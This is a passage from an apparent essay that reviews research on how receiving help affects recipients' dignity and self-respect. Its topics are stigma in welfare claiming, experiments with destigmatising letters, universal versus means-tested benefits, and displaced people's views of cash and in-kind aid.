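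Help can carry the same message when the recipient has shown no need for it. Schneider et al. (1996), in *Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help*, studied Black and white students in the United States, some of whom received unsolicited help of this kind from a white student. As predicted, Black students who received the help scored lower on a measure of self-esteem concerning competence than Black students who received none and white students who received it. A Black student has reason to suspect that such help reflects a stereotype, while a white student can attribute it to the helper's eagerness.

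Providers can reduce that suspicion by telling recipients why they were chosen. In studies Nadler reviewed, women who learned that they had been made leaders because of their sex thought less of their own leadership and chose easier tasks than women appointed on merit. In one of the studies, women who also received good information about their qualifications did not choose easier tasks. This would not work if the information were false, and a provider that selects people purely by group may have nothing true to tell them.

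### Generous gifts from richer people

Unlike help with a task, a gift need not suggest that the recipient has failed at anything. In *A Social Identity Threat Perspective on being the Target of Generosity*, Sandstrom, Schmader and colleagues tested whether gifts still have drawbacks for the recipient when the giver is better off. In one of four studies, 218 students received either $5 or $8 from a partner who had been given $10 to share. The partner was an actor, presented on a sheet of personal details as coming from a well-off family. Students who saw themselves as lower in social standing were more likely to think that the partner pitied them, particularly when they received $8. In two of the other studies, the researchers asked a total of 757 American adults to recall a generous gift from someone of equal or higher standing.

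Combining all four studies, Sandstrom and colleagues estimated that being lower in standing than the giver increased the feeling of being pitied by 0.63 standard deviations. It increased feelings such as shame and embarrassment by only 0.17 and reduced positive feelings by 0.20. Recipients still recognised the giver's generosity, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their self-esteem fell, so a rich person's gift may remind recipients of their rank without making them think worse of themselves. In Fisher and Nadler's 1976 experiment, by contrast, help from someone with ample resources lowered recipients' opinion of themselves, but Sandstrom and colleagues pointed out that this experiment had fewer than 20 people in each group.

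In the recalled cases, the effect of the giver's standing did not detectably depend on whether recipients had asked for the gift or needed it. People whose gift met a real need felt more self-conscious, whatever the giver's standing. Providers therefore cannot assume that need will remove the awkwardness of receiving, although Sandstrom and colleagues thought that extreme need probably would, since somebody dying of thirst is just glad of the water.

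Recipients also draw conclusions about the giver from the kind of help. Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, ran three experiments with 677 people in China, who read about technological aid from an invented "Country X". In the first experiment, readers rated Country X's warmth at 5.30 out of 7 when the aid was mostly licences and training, and at 3.58 when it was mostly finished products and components. They were also more inclined to think that Country X wanted to protect its own position when it gave mostly products and components.

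In the third experiment, the kind of aid affected perceived warmth when the aid concerned computer chips but not when it concerned olive oil. The effect was also smaller than in the first experiment, which Shi and colleagues attributed to not having asked these readers about Country X's motives. Some of the suspicion in the first experiment therefore probably came from the questions. All three experiments measured opinions of an imaginary helper, and a citizen can distrust a foreign government's motives without thinking less of herself.

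### Peace of mind or resignation

In Nadler and Halabi's first two experiments, help from a higher-status group hurt less when recipients thought the difference in status would last. A provider might conclude that it should avoid encouraging hopes of equality, because those hopes make help painful. Whether that would be kind or harmful depends on why recipients who expect no change are less upset.

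Recipients who think the gap is fixed may accept it. Someone who is not competing with the helper can enjoy the help. A man who has been blind from birth may accept for good that his neighbour can read print and he cannot, and let her read him his post without feeling defeated. Some of the students in the first experiment wrote back to their supposed partner. All six who had received help and thought the gap was fixed wrote friendly messages, such as thanks or hopes of cooperating. All three who had received help and thought the gap could change wrote some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself."

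The students who did not feel worse may equally have given up thinking of themselves as equals. Nadler and Halabi interpret a lower group's willingness to take such help as an acknowledgment that it is inferior, and the friendly notes are consistent with that. Mood ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because servile people can be cheerful. On this reading, the students who felt worse still thought of themselves as equals, and their irritation was a sign of self-respect.

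The model combines two beliefs, that the gap is permanent and that it is legitimate, but the experiments varied only the first. People can think an arrangement is unjust and also think it will never change, so students who believed the gap was fixed may have disagreed about whether it was fair, and the researchers did not ask them about this. Sandstrom and colleagues suggest that generosity might be less painful when differences are accepted and legitimate, but they did not test this.

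The effect on self-respect also depends on what the recipient accepts. The blind man accepts that his neighbour sees better than he does. If he came to accept that the neighbour should decide which letters he needs to hear, he would be accepting that his own choices count for less, and his self-respect would have suffered even if his mood had not. Researchers could test for this by asking recipients whether they see themselves as people with equal rights, as Renger's questionnaire does, or by having a helper overstep and recording who objects. Until someone does, a provider should not take recipients' calm as evidence that its help is harmless. This caution matters most where the gap is permanent, as with a lifelong disability or, in future, between people and a superintelligence, because the provider cannot then reassure recipients that they will catch up.

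### Choosing between hints and full solutions

Autonomy-oriented help is the better default where recipients want to manage alone and could learn to. Since helpers tend to give solutions to people of lower standing, a provider should offer everyone the same options and let recipients choose, rather than guess who is capable. It should also try to improve its relationship with recipients, because some people will refuse even hints from a group they are trying to catch up with. Halabi and Nadler (2017), in *The Intergroup Status as Helping Relations Model*, list trust, a sense of control, a shared identity and apology among the things that can make helping more equal.

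Sandstrom and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a gift of money encourages dependence or autonomy, because people can spend it on anything. A farmer with a failed pump could choose to use a grant to pay a mechanic or to buy tools and a manual.

Giving people a full solution, rather than teaching them to solve the problem themselves, is often right. It is clearly right when delay would be dangerous, as for a family stranded on the roof of a flooded house. It also makes sense when the recipient will not need the skill again, as for an immigrant who needs one birth certificate translated. In both cases the recipients probably agree that they cannot or need not do the job themselves. Nadler and Halabi expect people to accept full solutions readily when they agree that they cannot manage alone.

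Some recipients could learn but would rather not, because they are tired or have more important things to do. Insisting that they accept only a hint would override their choice for the sake of their independence. Hints can also be insulting if they imply that the recipient has not tried. A widow applying for a pension she is legally entitled to needs the payment, and a leaflet on budgeting would suggest that her poverty was her own fault.

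When recipients want to become independent but need help immediately, the provider can solve the problem first and then teach them to solve it themselves. The foreign engineers can restore power to the hospital tonight and start training their local replacements next week, provided the two groups agree on a date for handing over the station.

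## Deciding who qualifies: stigma and unclaimed benefits

Many people who qualify for government help never claim it. *It's Not Your Fault* (Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2022) puts the share of eligible American households that go without at between 20 and more than 50 per cent, depending on the programme. *Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 36 per cent of eligible people in France do not claim the minimum income for those out of work.

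One explanation for unclaimed benefits is that people are ashamed to claim them. If so, a rule about who qualifies can harm both those who claim and those who go without to avoid claiming. But some people have never heard of the benefit, and others are put off by the form. A provider that mistakes one reason for another will spend its money on the wrong remedy.

### Three kinds of stigma

In *Stigma in the System*, Davies, Evans and Cross (2025) studied British social security for the charity Turn2us. They surveyed 4,000 adults and interviewed 25 people, 13 of whom had experience of claiming. They distinguished three kinds of stigma. Perceived stigma is a person's belief that society thinks badly of claimants, experienced stigma is discrediting treatment that claimants receive, and internalised stigma is when claimants come to believe the bad opinions themselves.

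A roofer who injures his back and has to stop work may put off claiming benefits because he expects his old workmates to call him a scrounger, which is perceived stigma. When he does claim, an official may question him as though he were lying about his back, which is experienced stigma. If he later concludes that he is a scrounger, he has internalised the stigma. Each kind can occur without the others. For example, he may despise himself even if his workmates are sympathetic and the official is kind.

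In the survey, 64 per cent of current claimants felt that the system was trying to catch them out, and 49 per cent agreed that it made them feel undeserving of any money. Interviewees complained of intrusive monitoring and of errors that were hard to correct. Some said their disability benefit assessors had misreported what happened in the assessment. Providers have the most control over this kind of stigma because it comes from their own staff and rules. Claimants and welfare advisers suggested abolishing sanctions and giving assessors more training and more freedom over what evidence to accept, but the study did not test these changes.

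The public's views are more mixed than claimants may expect. Davies and colleagues found that 71 per cent of all respondents thought people shouldn't feel ashamed of claiming what they are entitled to, and 79 per cent would encourage a loved one in financial difficulty to apply. But they also found that people commonly believed many claimants are not in genuine need. A claimant may therefore meet people who support her right to claim but who still wonder whether she is cheating.

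Some non-claimants attach little stigma to other people's claims but would themselves claim only as a last resort. When the researchers sorted non-claimants by their attitudes, 22 per cent fell into this group. They are like the people described earlier who think they should pay their own way. Telling them that nobody will look down on them may do little, because they are not worried about other people's opinions.

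### The claiming model

Economists usually assume that people prefer more money to less, so unclaimed benefits puzzled them. In 1983 the American economist Robert Moffitt proposed that people weigh the money against the stigma of taking it. Castell and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, in which a person applies if

b + ε − c − s > 0

Here b is the benefit she is entitled to, ε is the error in her estimate of it (negative if she expects too little), c is the effort of applying, and s is the stigma. To add these up, effort and stigma must be expressed in money, for instance as the smallest payment that would persuade her to put up with them.

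The following people are invented. All are entitled to a benefit, and the amounts are in pounds for one year.

| Person | Benefit (b) | What they expect (b + ε) | Effort (c) | Stigma (s) | Balance | Claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 500 | Yes |
| Brian | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 300 | −100 | No |
| Carol | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | −100 | No |
| Dennis | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | −100 | No |
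| Edith | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,500 | 3,300 | Yes |

Three of the five do not claim, each for a different reason. Dennis is unusually ashamed, Brian has underestimated the benefit, and Carol, who perhaps reads badly or lives far from the office, finds it very hard to apply. A researcher who had only the official records might put all three cases down to shame. Edith feels the most stigma of all but claims anyway because she cannot do without £5,000. High take-up is therefore poor evidence that a scheme treats people well. A provider could get nearly everyone to claim by making the benefit large and the alternatives dreadful, however badly its officials behaved.

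Asking what share of non-take-up is due to stigma doesn't help much. A kinder letter that reduced everyone's stigma by £150 would bring in Brian, Carol and Dennis, but so would a shorter form that saved everyone £150 of effort. Stigma and effort have the same place in the formula, as Castell and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot separate them using take-up alone. They have to change one and hold the other constant. Even then, if a shorter form brings in many claimants, some of them may have been ashamed.

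The formula also treats all stigma as one quantity, though it can affect self-respect in opposite ways. One woman may refuse to claim because she has lost some of her self-respect and thinks people like her deserve nothing. Another may give up the money to protect her self-respect, because an official would question her about who she sleeps with and she thinks no one has a right to ask. Both have a large s.

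### Trying kinder words

Lasky-Fink and Linos changed the wording of official messages about emergency rent assistance during the Covid-19 pandemic, in two experiments covering 117,073 email and postal addresses. In Austin, Texas, the city emailed 54,544 residents about the programme. A random half got plain information, and the rest got the same information with changes meant to reduce stigma. For example, the city wrote that struggling to pay the rent was no one's fault, and that the programme was there to help eligible residents get the assistance they deserved.

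In Denver, the researchers randomly assigned 62,529 households to receive no postcard, a plain one or a destigmatising one, then counted applications over eight weeks. Counting applications is a stricter test than counting clicks on an email link, as in Austin, because clicking takes almost no effort and doesn't commit anyone to anything.

A third experiment, which Lasky-Fink (2023) reports in *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net*, concerned CalFresh, California's version of the national food benefit. The state had temporarily widened eligibility, and 275,977 students who probably qualified received either the existing email, which was long and hard to follow, a simplified version, or the simplified version with reassuring phrases such as "it's okay to need help". Some students in each of the simplified-email groups also got a postcard.

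| Experiment and outcome | Plain or simplified message | Destigmatising message |
|---|---|---|
| Austin: clicked on a link to the application | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Denver: asked for an application form | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Denver: submitted an application | 0.66% | 0.73% |
| California, email only: applied | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| California, email and postcard: applied | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Only the Austin difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The increase of about 11 per cent in completed applications that Lasky-Fink and Linos report in their summary is the Denver difference of 0.07 percentage points, or about 15 extra applications among nearly 21,000 households. According to Lasky-Fink's dissertation, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.2 percentage points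 or more, so it neither shows that the wording worked nor rules out a small benefit.

Sending people a message raised applications more than changing its wording did. In Denver, 0.73 per cent of households that got the destigmatising postcard applied, significantly more than the 0.53 per cent of those that got no postcard. In California, students who got a postcard as well as an email were 68 per cent more likely to apply than those who got only an email. It is unclear whether the postcard itself helped or whether students needed a second reminder. Simplifying the original email raised the application rate from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent, and the reassuring phrases had no further effect.

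Some students had said in interviews that they worried claiming would take money from people who needed it more. One of the California messages responded to this worry by assuring students that there was enough for everyone eligible. It also did no better than the simplified text, but the worry shows another reason besides shame for not claiming, since a student who leaves the money for somebody hungrier may still think well of himself.

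The kinder words may still have changed how people felt. Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 622 low-income Americans one of the two Denver postcards and asked how they would feel about receiving the assistance. Those who saw the destigmatising card reported 0.3 points less internalised stigma on a seven-point scale, a significant difference. The difference in how much contempt they expected from others was smaller and may have been due to chance. In another group of 636 people, the card didn't change how hard they thought it would be to apply or how likely they thought they were to get money, which is some evidence that the wording affected shame and not the other terms in the formula. They found the destigmatising card slightly less credible than the plain one. Unrequested reassurance may make people wonder whether they have something to be ashamed of, though the study did not test this.

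The wording may also have mattered more to some renters than to others. In Denver, Black residents submitted 5 per cent of the applications from the group sent no postcard, 17 per cent from the group sent the plain one and 26 per cent from the group sent the destigmatising one. Lasky-Fink calls this analysis exploratory. Race was recorded for only about a third of the roughly 400 applicants, and the differences fall just short of statistical significance.

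### Help with the form

In France, Castell and colleagues invited a random half of a sample of job seekers to an hour with a social worker, who checked which of 15 benefits they could claim. Some invitations included a leaflet with three true stories, about job loss after a birth, bereavement and separation, which presented benefits as a legal right. People who got the leaflet were slightly less likely to attend than those who got the plain invitation, and no more likely to end up with a new benefit. The researchers consider this evidence inconclusive, because interviews suggested that job seekers did not remember the leaflets and because a leaflet may be too weak to reduce deep shame.

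The meeting itself worked much better. About 21 per cent of those invited attended, and attending raised the chance of receiving a new benefit within six months by 8 percentage points, from a base of 27 per cent. For income benefits, the gain was 7 points from a base of 15 per cent. Attending had no clear effect on health benefits, which the social workers could discuss but could not help people start applying for, because a different agency ran them. If the meetings had worked mainly by informing people or making them less ashamed, claims for health benefits should have risen too.

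In a second experiment, the researchers emailed 20,000 job seekers a link to an online calculator that estimated what they could claim. Eighteen per cent completed a calculation at once, and most of these learned that they were eligible for something. Eight months later, the emailed group was only 0.3 percentage points more likely to be receiving a benefit than a comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Castell and colleagues conclude that the effort of applying was the main obstacle. They are probably right, but on the same measure, the first experiment's invitation to a meeting raised take-up by only 0.7 points, which is too close to 0.3 to show that the meeting worked better than the calculator.

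They also estimated that the people least likely to come had the most to gain. Attending would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among people who stayed away when invited, compared with 7 points among those who came. A provider that offers help with applying and waits for people to accept is therefore likely to miss those who need it most. Some people may have stayed away out of shame.

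### Benefits that recipients hide

Because many things besides stigma affect take-up, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, looked for stigma among people who had already claimed. Some recipients tell survey interviewers that they receive nothing. They know about the benefit and have filled in the form, so neither ignorance nor paperwork can explain why they hide it.

Recipients were less likely to hide a benefit if more people in their local network also received it. For the American food benefit, the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary *Stigma in Welfare Programs* reports that recipients were 0.9 percentage points less likely to misreport where local participation was 10 percentage points higher. The link was stronger when an interviewer asked the questions, in person or by telephone, than when people returned a form by post. Forgetting would not explain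 this difference, since people have no reason to forget more in front of an interviewer. Celhay and colleagues also found that general differences in the accuracy of survey answers could not account for the pattern.

This is good evidence that stigma exists, but it concerns what recipients expect others to think. A woman who denies receiving food assistance may be ashamed of it, or may think it is none of the interviewer's business. The evidence is also of little use in explaining non-take-up, because stigma had not stopped any of these people from claiming. It does suggest that claiming becomes less embarrassing when it is common. If so, low take-up can sustain itself, because each person who stays away leaves the remaining claimants more conspicuous. Helping people with their forms might then reduce stigma, even if the provider never mentions it.

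### Claimants' opinions of themselves

It is harder to establish whether claiming makes people think less of themselves. Some of the British interviewees had come to believe what others said about claimants, and Davies and colleagues report that this lowered their self-worth. Others protected themselves by insisting that they were not typical claimants. This can preserve a person's self-esteem, but it means accepting that the stereotype is true of other claimants.

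In the survey, 51 per cent of claimants said applying had made their mental health worse. Many people apply just after losing a job or falling ill, and respondents judged for themselves how much of the harm came from applying. They may well be right, particularly about the disability assessments that interviewees found hard, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm a better process would prevent.

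Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, measured stigma more carefully, in four surveys of a total of 11,164 Americans. They used the first two to build a scale of 15 statements. Four of these concern internalised stigma, for example "I would think less of myself if I received" a named benefit. The others cover respondents' own views of recipients, the contempt respondents would expect from other people, and how they would expect to be treated when applying for or using the benefit.

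In the third survey, people who felt more internalised stigma were less willing to apply. Low-income respondents whose internalised stigma was one standard deviation higher were 18.8 percentage points less likely to be willing. The corresponding difference was 12.3 points for respondents' own view of recipients, and smaller still for the contempt or bad treatment they expected. Shame therefore seems to matter more than the fear of other people's opinions. But these are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and people who don't want to apply for some other reason may say they would be ashamed. Stated willingness is also not the same as applying, as the Denver postcards showed.

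People whose households already received government assistance scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on internalised stigma than people whose households did not. This doesn't establish that claiming causes no shame, because the most ashamed people may never have applied. Alternatively, people may feel less ashamed once they have claimed and found it bearable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people from before their first claim. They would also have to ask whether claimants still think they have the same rights as anyone else, because this scale measures something closer to self-esteem than to self-respect.

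### Means tests, universal benefits and automatic payment

A means-tested benefit goes only to people with low incomes, while a universal benefit goes to everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all pensioners. In the third survey by Lasky-Fink and colleagues, respondents attached 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations more stigma to means-tested programmes than to Social Security, the American public pension, depending on the kind of stigma. The researchers treat Social Security as a universal programme, but American workers pay for it through a tax on their wages, so people may respect it because they think pensioners have earned it. People might have less respect for a universal payment to recipients who had contributed nothing.

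The fourth survey is better evidence because the researchers varied the programme design themselves. Its 4,000 respondents read pairs of descriptions of imaginary programmes, which differed at random in ten features, and chose the programme in each pair that carried more stigma. Programmes limited to families of three with incomes of $10,000 or less were 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points more likely to be chosen than programmes open to families with incomes up to $58,000. Wider eligibility seems to reduce stigma, though the difference is modest and comes from people judging imaginary programmes.

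Making a benefit easier to use did not reduce shame in the same way. Respondents were 1.9 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme that gave goods or services than of one that gave unrestricted cash. When a programme had demanding requirements, conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed, while liberals were 3.2 points more likely. Perhaps conservatives think passing a hard test proves they deserve the help. The same test would exclude people like Carol, who deserve the help just as much but cannot get through the paperwork.

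Public stigma also affects the rules. In the third survey, people with worse opinions of recipients were more willing to accept hurdles such as work requirements and extra documents. An opinion one standard deviation worse went with a willingness 0.40 standard deviations higher. If voters get the hurdles they want, stigma keeps people from claiming even when they feel no shame, because applying takes longer.

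The usual argument for a means test is that it costs less. To see how far that is true, suppose a town has 200 poor adults and 800 better-off ones, and wants to give every poor adult an extra £1,000 a year. If it uses a means test, only 60 per cent of the poor adults apply. It could instead use tax records to find poor adults and pay them automatically, but the records miss 20 of them. Or it could pay everyone and recover the cost by taxing the better-off.

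| Design | Poor adults who get the money | Total payments | Net cost to better-off adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means test with application | 120 of 200 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Automatic payment from records | 180 of 200 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Universal payment | 200 of 200 | £1,000,000 | £200,000 |

The means test is cheapest because 80 poor adults get nothing. If all 200 claimed, it would cost the better-off £200,000, the same as the universal payment. These figures exclude administration, which would probably add most to the means test because officials have to check every claim. But under the universal payment, the town has to tax each better-off adult £1,250 and hand £1,000 of it back. Voters may see only the tax, and higher tax rates might change how much people work.

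Taxing back a universal payment still requires a means test, since somebody has to find out who is poor. But everyone files the same tax return, and nobody has to go to an office and ask for help because they are poor. Their neighbours receive the payment too, so getting it doesn't reveal that someone is poor. Davies and colleagues found that many people who do not claim feel they pay into the system and get little out of it. A universal payment might ease that resentment, although they would notice if it all went back in tax.

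Automatic payment reaches people who don't know that they qualify, and it removes the effort of applying. It would bring in Brian and Carol, and probably Dennis, who would not have to ask for anything. Davies and colleagues found that stigma more often delayed claims than prevented them, and that people borrowed money or used food banks in the meantime. Automatic payment would prevent these delays. However, people would still know that the money was for the poor. Some might feel worse about receiving it unasked because an official had decided that they were needy, just as the Black students in the experiment on assumptive help felt worse after receiving help they hadn't requested. The payment letter should explain which rule the person meets and make the payment easy to decline.

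A government can only pay benefits automatically if its records are good enough. In France, separate agencies run income, health and unemployment benefits, with different procedures and eligibility rules, so no single office could easily work out what a person is due. Records also tend to miss people with irregular earnings or no fixed address. If errors in the records lead to overpayment, the government may later demand the money back from someone who never asked for it and has already spent it. A provider that pays automatically should therefore keep an ordinary way to apply, and bear the cost of its own mistakes.

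Some needs vary too much for a flat payment. One disabled person may need a ramp, and another may need six hours of help a day, so someone has to assess what each person needs. But the provider can limit its questions to what affects the amount, use evidence that a doctor or another office already holds, and avoid reassessing people whose condition will not change, such as someone who has lost both legs.

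## Delivering aid: what recipients in different cultures find dignified

Humanitarian organisations usually promise to deliver aid with dignity, but few explain what they mean by that. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, spent two years asking displaced people what dignity meant to them and whether the aid they received respected it. *Dignity and humanitarian action in displacement* (Mosel and Holloway, 2019) compares the answers from six countries.

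| Displaced people | Individual interviews | Group discussions | What dignity included besides respect and self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghans in Afghanistan | 6 | 3 | Religious practice |
| Colombians in Colombia | 6 | 4 | Justice |
| Filipinos in the Philippines | 76 | 0 | Honour |
| Rohingya in Bangladesh | 75 | 11 | Religious practice |
| South Sudanese, mostly abroad | 25 | 4 | Education, for young people |
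| Syrians in Lebanon | 59 | 14 | Legal rights |

The researchers also interviewed 100 aid workers. Most of the evidence comes from three of the six countries, and a handful of interviews cannot show what displaced Afghans or Colombians think in general.

### What displaced people mean by dignity

People in all six studies connected dignity with respect and with self-reliance, which usually meant earning a living and providing for their families. They differed over whether dignity belonged to individuals or to groups. Holloway and Fan (2018), in *Dignity and the displaced Rohingya in Bangladesh*, found that Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, most of them Muslim, thought of dignity as something a family or community has together. One community leader said it was possible only when everybody had it. Both men and women thought a family's dignity depended on its women being able to keep purdah, the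 custom of covering themselves and staying apart from unrelated men.

Syrians in Lebanon talked about dignity in individual terms more often than the Rohingya did. *Dignity and displaced Syrians in Lebanon* (Grandi, Mansour and Holloway, 2018) reported the views of 126 people, who described dignity as rights, respect and independence and hardly mentioned religion. Some also felt humiliated when anyone insulted another Syrian, so the difference between the two groups is one of emphasis.

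The difference between the Rohingya and the Syrians may reflect what each group had lost as well as its culture. Mosel and Holloway suggest that the Rohingya may have spoken collectively because Myanmar had persecuted them as a group. Almost three-quarters of Syrians in Lebanon had no valid residency papers, and the law barred Syrian teachers, doctors and engineers from their professions. People in that position would probably talk about rights wherever they came from.

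The choice of words also affected the answers. In the Philippines, one of the local words for dignity was *maratabat*, which connotes the respect due to a particular rank or status, according to *The Dignity Report* by the research organisation IDinsight. A person can lose rank and still regard herself as everyone's equal, so an injury to *maratabat* need not injure her self-respect.

Much the same is true of dignity in the other interviews, where people mostly described how others treated them. A geophysics graduate who worked as a cashier in Beirut told the researchers that Syrians ignored insults because they had no power to answer, not because they lacked dignity. His self-respect seems to have survived very poor treatment. The interviews probably missed some people who had fared worse, because about a dozen Syrians declined to take part, and some said they had no dignity left to talk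 about.

Only a quarter of the Syrians interviewed individually mentioned aid agencies when asked general questions about dignity. The Syrians talked more about police, employers, landlords and neighbours. Aid workers in Lebanon defined dignity much as Syrians did, yet Syrians found the aid effort undignified. In Bangladesh, aid workers and the Rohingya defined dignity differently, but the Rohingya still thought the response put their dignity first, largely because they were now safe and could practise their religion. Recipients seem to judge aid partly by comparison with what they had before, so their praise or criticism is an imperfect measure of how well a provider has done.

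Where people value self-reliance, receiving aid can hurt their dignity however well it is delivered. Many Rohingya said they had felt both most and least dignified when they crossed the border and strangers helped them. They felt that somebody had recognised what they had been through, but they also realised that they could no longer look after their own families. Whether or not relief itself makes people dependent, the law in Bangladesh would have kept the Rohingya dependent by denying them the right to work.

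### Queues, explanations and manners

Interviewees emphasised how organisations gave aid more than what they gave, and people in every country mentioned queues. Several Rohingya said people had shouted at them or beaten them with sticks while they waited. South Sudanese women felt humiliated when staff handed them "dignity kits" of sanitary supplies in a food queue full of men. In the Philippines, pride kept many people who needed help from queuing. Interviewees in three of the countries said they would rather have aid delivered to their homes.

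Recipients also wanted to know why some people got aid and others did not. Rohingya families accepted that a household twice the size should get twice the food, but could not see why it should also get an extra lantern when every family had one home to light. Displaced Colombians said they did not feel slighted when women or disabled people came first, as long as somebody explained why. In Lebanon, nearly 70 per cent of registered refugees were eligible for cash from the United Nations refugee agency, but only 17 per cent of displaced Syrians received it. Many Syrians thought the agency picked names at random. Aid organisations were reluctant to publish their criteria, partly because they feared people would cheat.

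The charity GiveDirectly tried a more open method in Kiryandongo, a refugee settlement in Uganda. Over three years it sent $1,000 by mobile phone to each of about 10,000 refugee households and about 5,000 Ugandan households nearby. According to IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community*, GiveDirectly held a public lottery to decide who would be enrolled first, and even people who drew a late place were satisfied with it. But people can accept a late turn more easily than getting nothing, so the same lottery might have caused more resentment in Lebanon.

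IDinsight's *Dignity and Cash* draws on 61 interviews and one group discussion with South Sudanese refugees and Ugandans at Kiryandongo. Most thought GiveDirectly had been fair and respectful, and like the interviewees in the other six countries, they cared most about how aid was delivered. They wanted clearer explanations of how GiveDirectly chose people, particularly among the Ugandans. The interviews were part of an evaluation of the programme, and people who have received $1,000, or are waiting for it, have a reason to speak well of GiveDirectly.

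They also valued greetings, courteous language and home visits. It is less clear how much small courtesies can achieve by themselves. IDinsight's earlier report describes an experiment in Nairobi in which researchers invited people to a study with an ordinary message, one that used their name, or one that used their name and offered a choice of times. Attendance was between 10.5 and 13 per cent in all three groups, and the courtesies made no significant difference to generosity, wellbeing or people's belief in their own abilities. An invitation may be too minor to have such effects, whereas a refugee who needs food from an official has much more reason to care how he speaks to her.

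The same report covers two studies of remembered disrespect. In Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, 239 people described the last time someone disrespected them. Those who had experienced more disrespect felt less happy and less empowered, but unhappy people may notice and remember more slights. In the second study, researchers randomly assigned about 800 Americans to write about a time when others had affirmed their dignity, a time when others had denied it, or the previous day. Those who recalled a denial rated their status in life marginally lower than those who recalled an affirmation, and were slightly less willing to give time to help researchers. Random assignment makes this study better evidence of cause and effect, though the effects were small and few of the participants are likely to have been living on aid.

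Mosel and Holloway's interviews did not support their expectation that local organisations would give more dignified aid than international ones. Most Rohingya could not tell which organisations were local, and many recipients thought the difference did not matter. Some had bad experiences with local staff in particular. One Rohingya man said that Bangladeshi staff spoke to refugees as Burmese soldiers had, and many Syrians accused Lebanese organisations of favouring their own relatives. These staff were local to the host country and had no special tie to the refugees, so the interviews do not show whether refugees would rather receive help from one another.

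Help from neighbours or friends can also be hard to accept. *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel* (Ekeland, 2021) describes a small South African township where residents organised food parcels after the government broke its promise to provide for people during lockdown. Taking food from neighbours exposed people to public humiliation because it left them indebted to someone they saw every day. Depending on the government did not always cause the same anxiety. The Japanese students who imagined being helped by an intimate friend reacted similarly.

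### Cash, vouchers and goods

Aid workers in Lebanon told the Overseas Development Institute that "cash is dignity". They have good reason to think so, since people who receive money can decide what they need and may not have to queue for it in public. The evidence supports the claim that cash is usually more dignified than other forms of aid, but not that giving cash is enough to make aid dignified.

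The best test comes from *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019). Shapiro randomly assigned 3,008 adults in poor farming areas of Kenya to receive either a programme or its cost in cash. The programmes were farm training, seed and fertiliser, or 25 chicks with some feed. The cash ranged from about $14 to $120 and arrived by mobile phone. About six months later, his team interviewed 2,887 of the adults again and found no significant difference between the two groups in what they consumed or owned, or in how reliably they could eat.

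Recipients of cash scored 0.125 standard deviations higher on an index of autonomy, dignity and trust than people who got a programme. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical cash recipient would have scored higher than about 55 per cent of programme recipients, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The answers to the separate questions are more informative than the index.

| Statement | Effect of getting cash instead of a programme | Statistically significant? |
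|---|---|---|
| The aid was tailored to solve my problems | +0.25 points | Yes |
| The organisation treated me as an individual | +0.25 points | Yes |
| The organisation treated me with contempt | −0.11 points | Yes |
| The organisation treated me as an equal | +0.03 points | No |
| Other people and organisations enable me to live with dignity | −0.02 points | No |
| I make important decisions in my life for myself | −0.01 points | No |
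| I felt I could ask the organisation for what I needed | −6 percentage points | Yes |

Cash improved people's opinion of the organisation but did not detectably change whether they felt treated as equals or thought they ran their own lives, the two measures closest to self-respect. A single payment of $120 or less is unlikely to change how someone sees her whole life, so larger or regular payments might still have an effect.

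The last row of the table shows that cash recipients felt less able to ask for what they needed. Shapiro does not explain why, but it may be because people in the programmes met trainers or delivery staff, while cash recipients got a telephone call and a transfer. Syrians in Lebanon had a similar complaint about text messages, since they did not think an agency could understand their situation without coming to see it. A provider that switches to cash to save on staff may therefore lose personal contact that recipients value.

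Recipients' own preferences also varied from place to place.

| Place | What people preferred | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Cash, for 37 of the 38 people asked | Independence, privacy, and bills such as rent that goods cannot pay |
| Colombia | Mixed views of cash | It let people decide, but some had to queue for up to 12 hours for it |
| Philippines, for food | Cash | More variety than rice, noodles and tins |
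| Philippines, for house repairs | Building materials | Officials might steal cash but would leave materials alone |
| Bangladesh, recent arrivals | Cash | Families could buy what they would use |
| Bangladesh, over ten years in camps | Goods | Goods were reliable, and local shops might run out |

In Nayapara, a camp in Bangladesh, people overwhelmingly preferred cash because local people and some aid workers charged them rent or demanded bribes. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about which kind of aid they found dignified. At Kiryandongo, people leaned towards cash, but some refugees wanted goods, even though *Cash transfers amid shocks* (Gupta, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found that cash was still benefiting refugee households in several ways after 19 months.

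A voucher falls between cash and food. It leaves the holder some choice, but only among approved goods or shops, and using it can show others at the till that she is on aid. Shapiro cites a comparison of cash, vouchers and food in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen, in which the form of aid made little difference to how much people ate and some difference to what they ate. Because the comparison concerns diet, it does not show which form recipients find most respectful. Where shops are working and prices are stable, a voucher seems to offer the recipient no advantage over cash, though it may reassure donors.

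The Americans who judged imaginary welfare programmes, however, said they would be slightly more ashamed of receiving unrestricted cash than goods or services. They may have been thinking of what other Americans say about people who live on handouts. People in a camp where everyone receives the same payment don't have that reason to feel singled out.

### Describing the money

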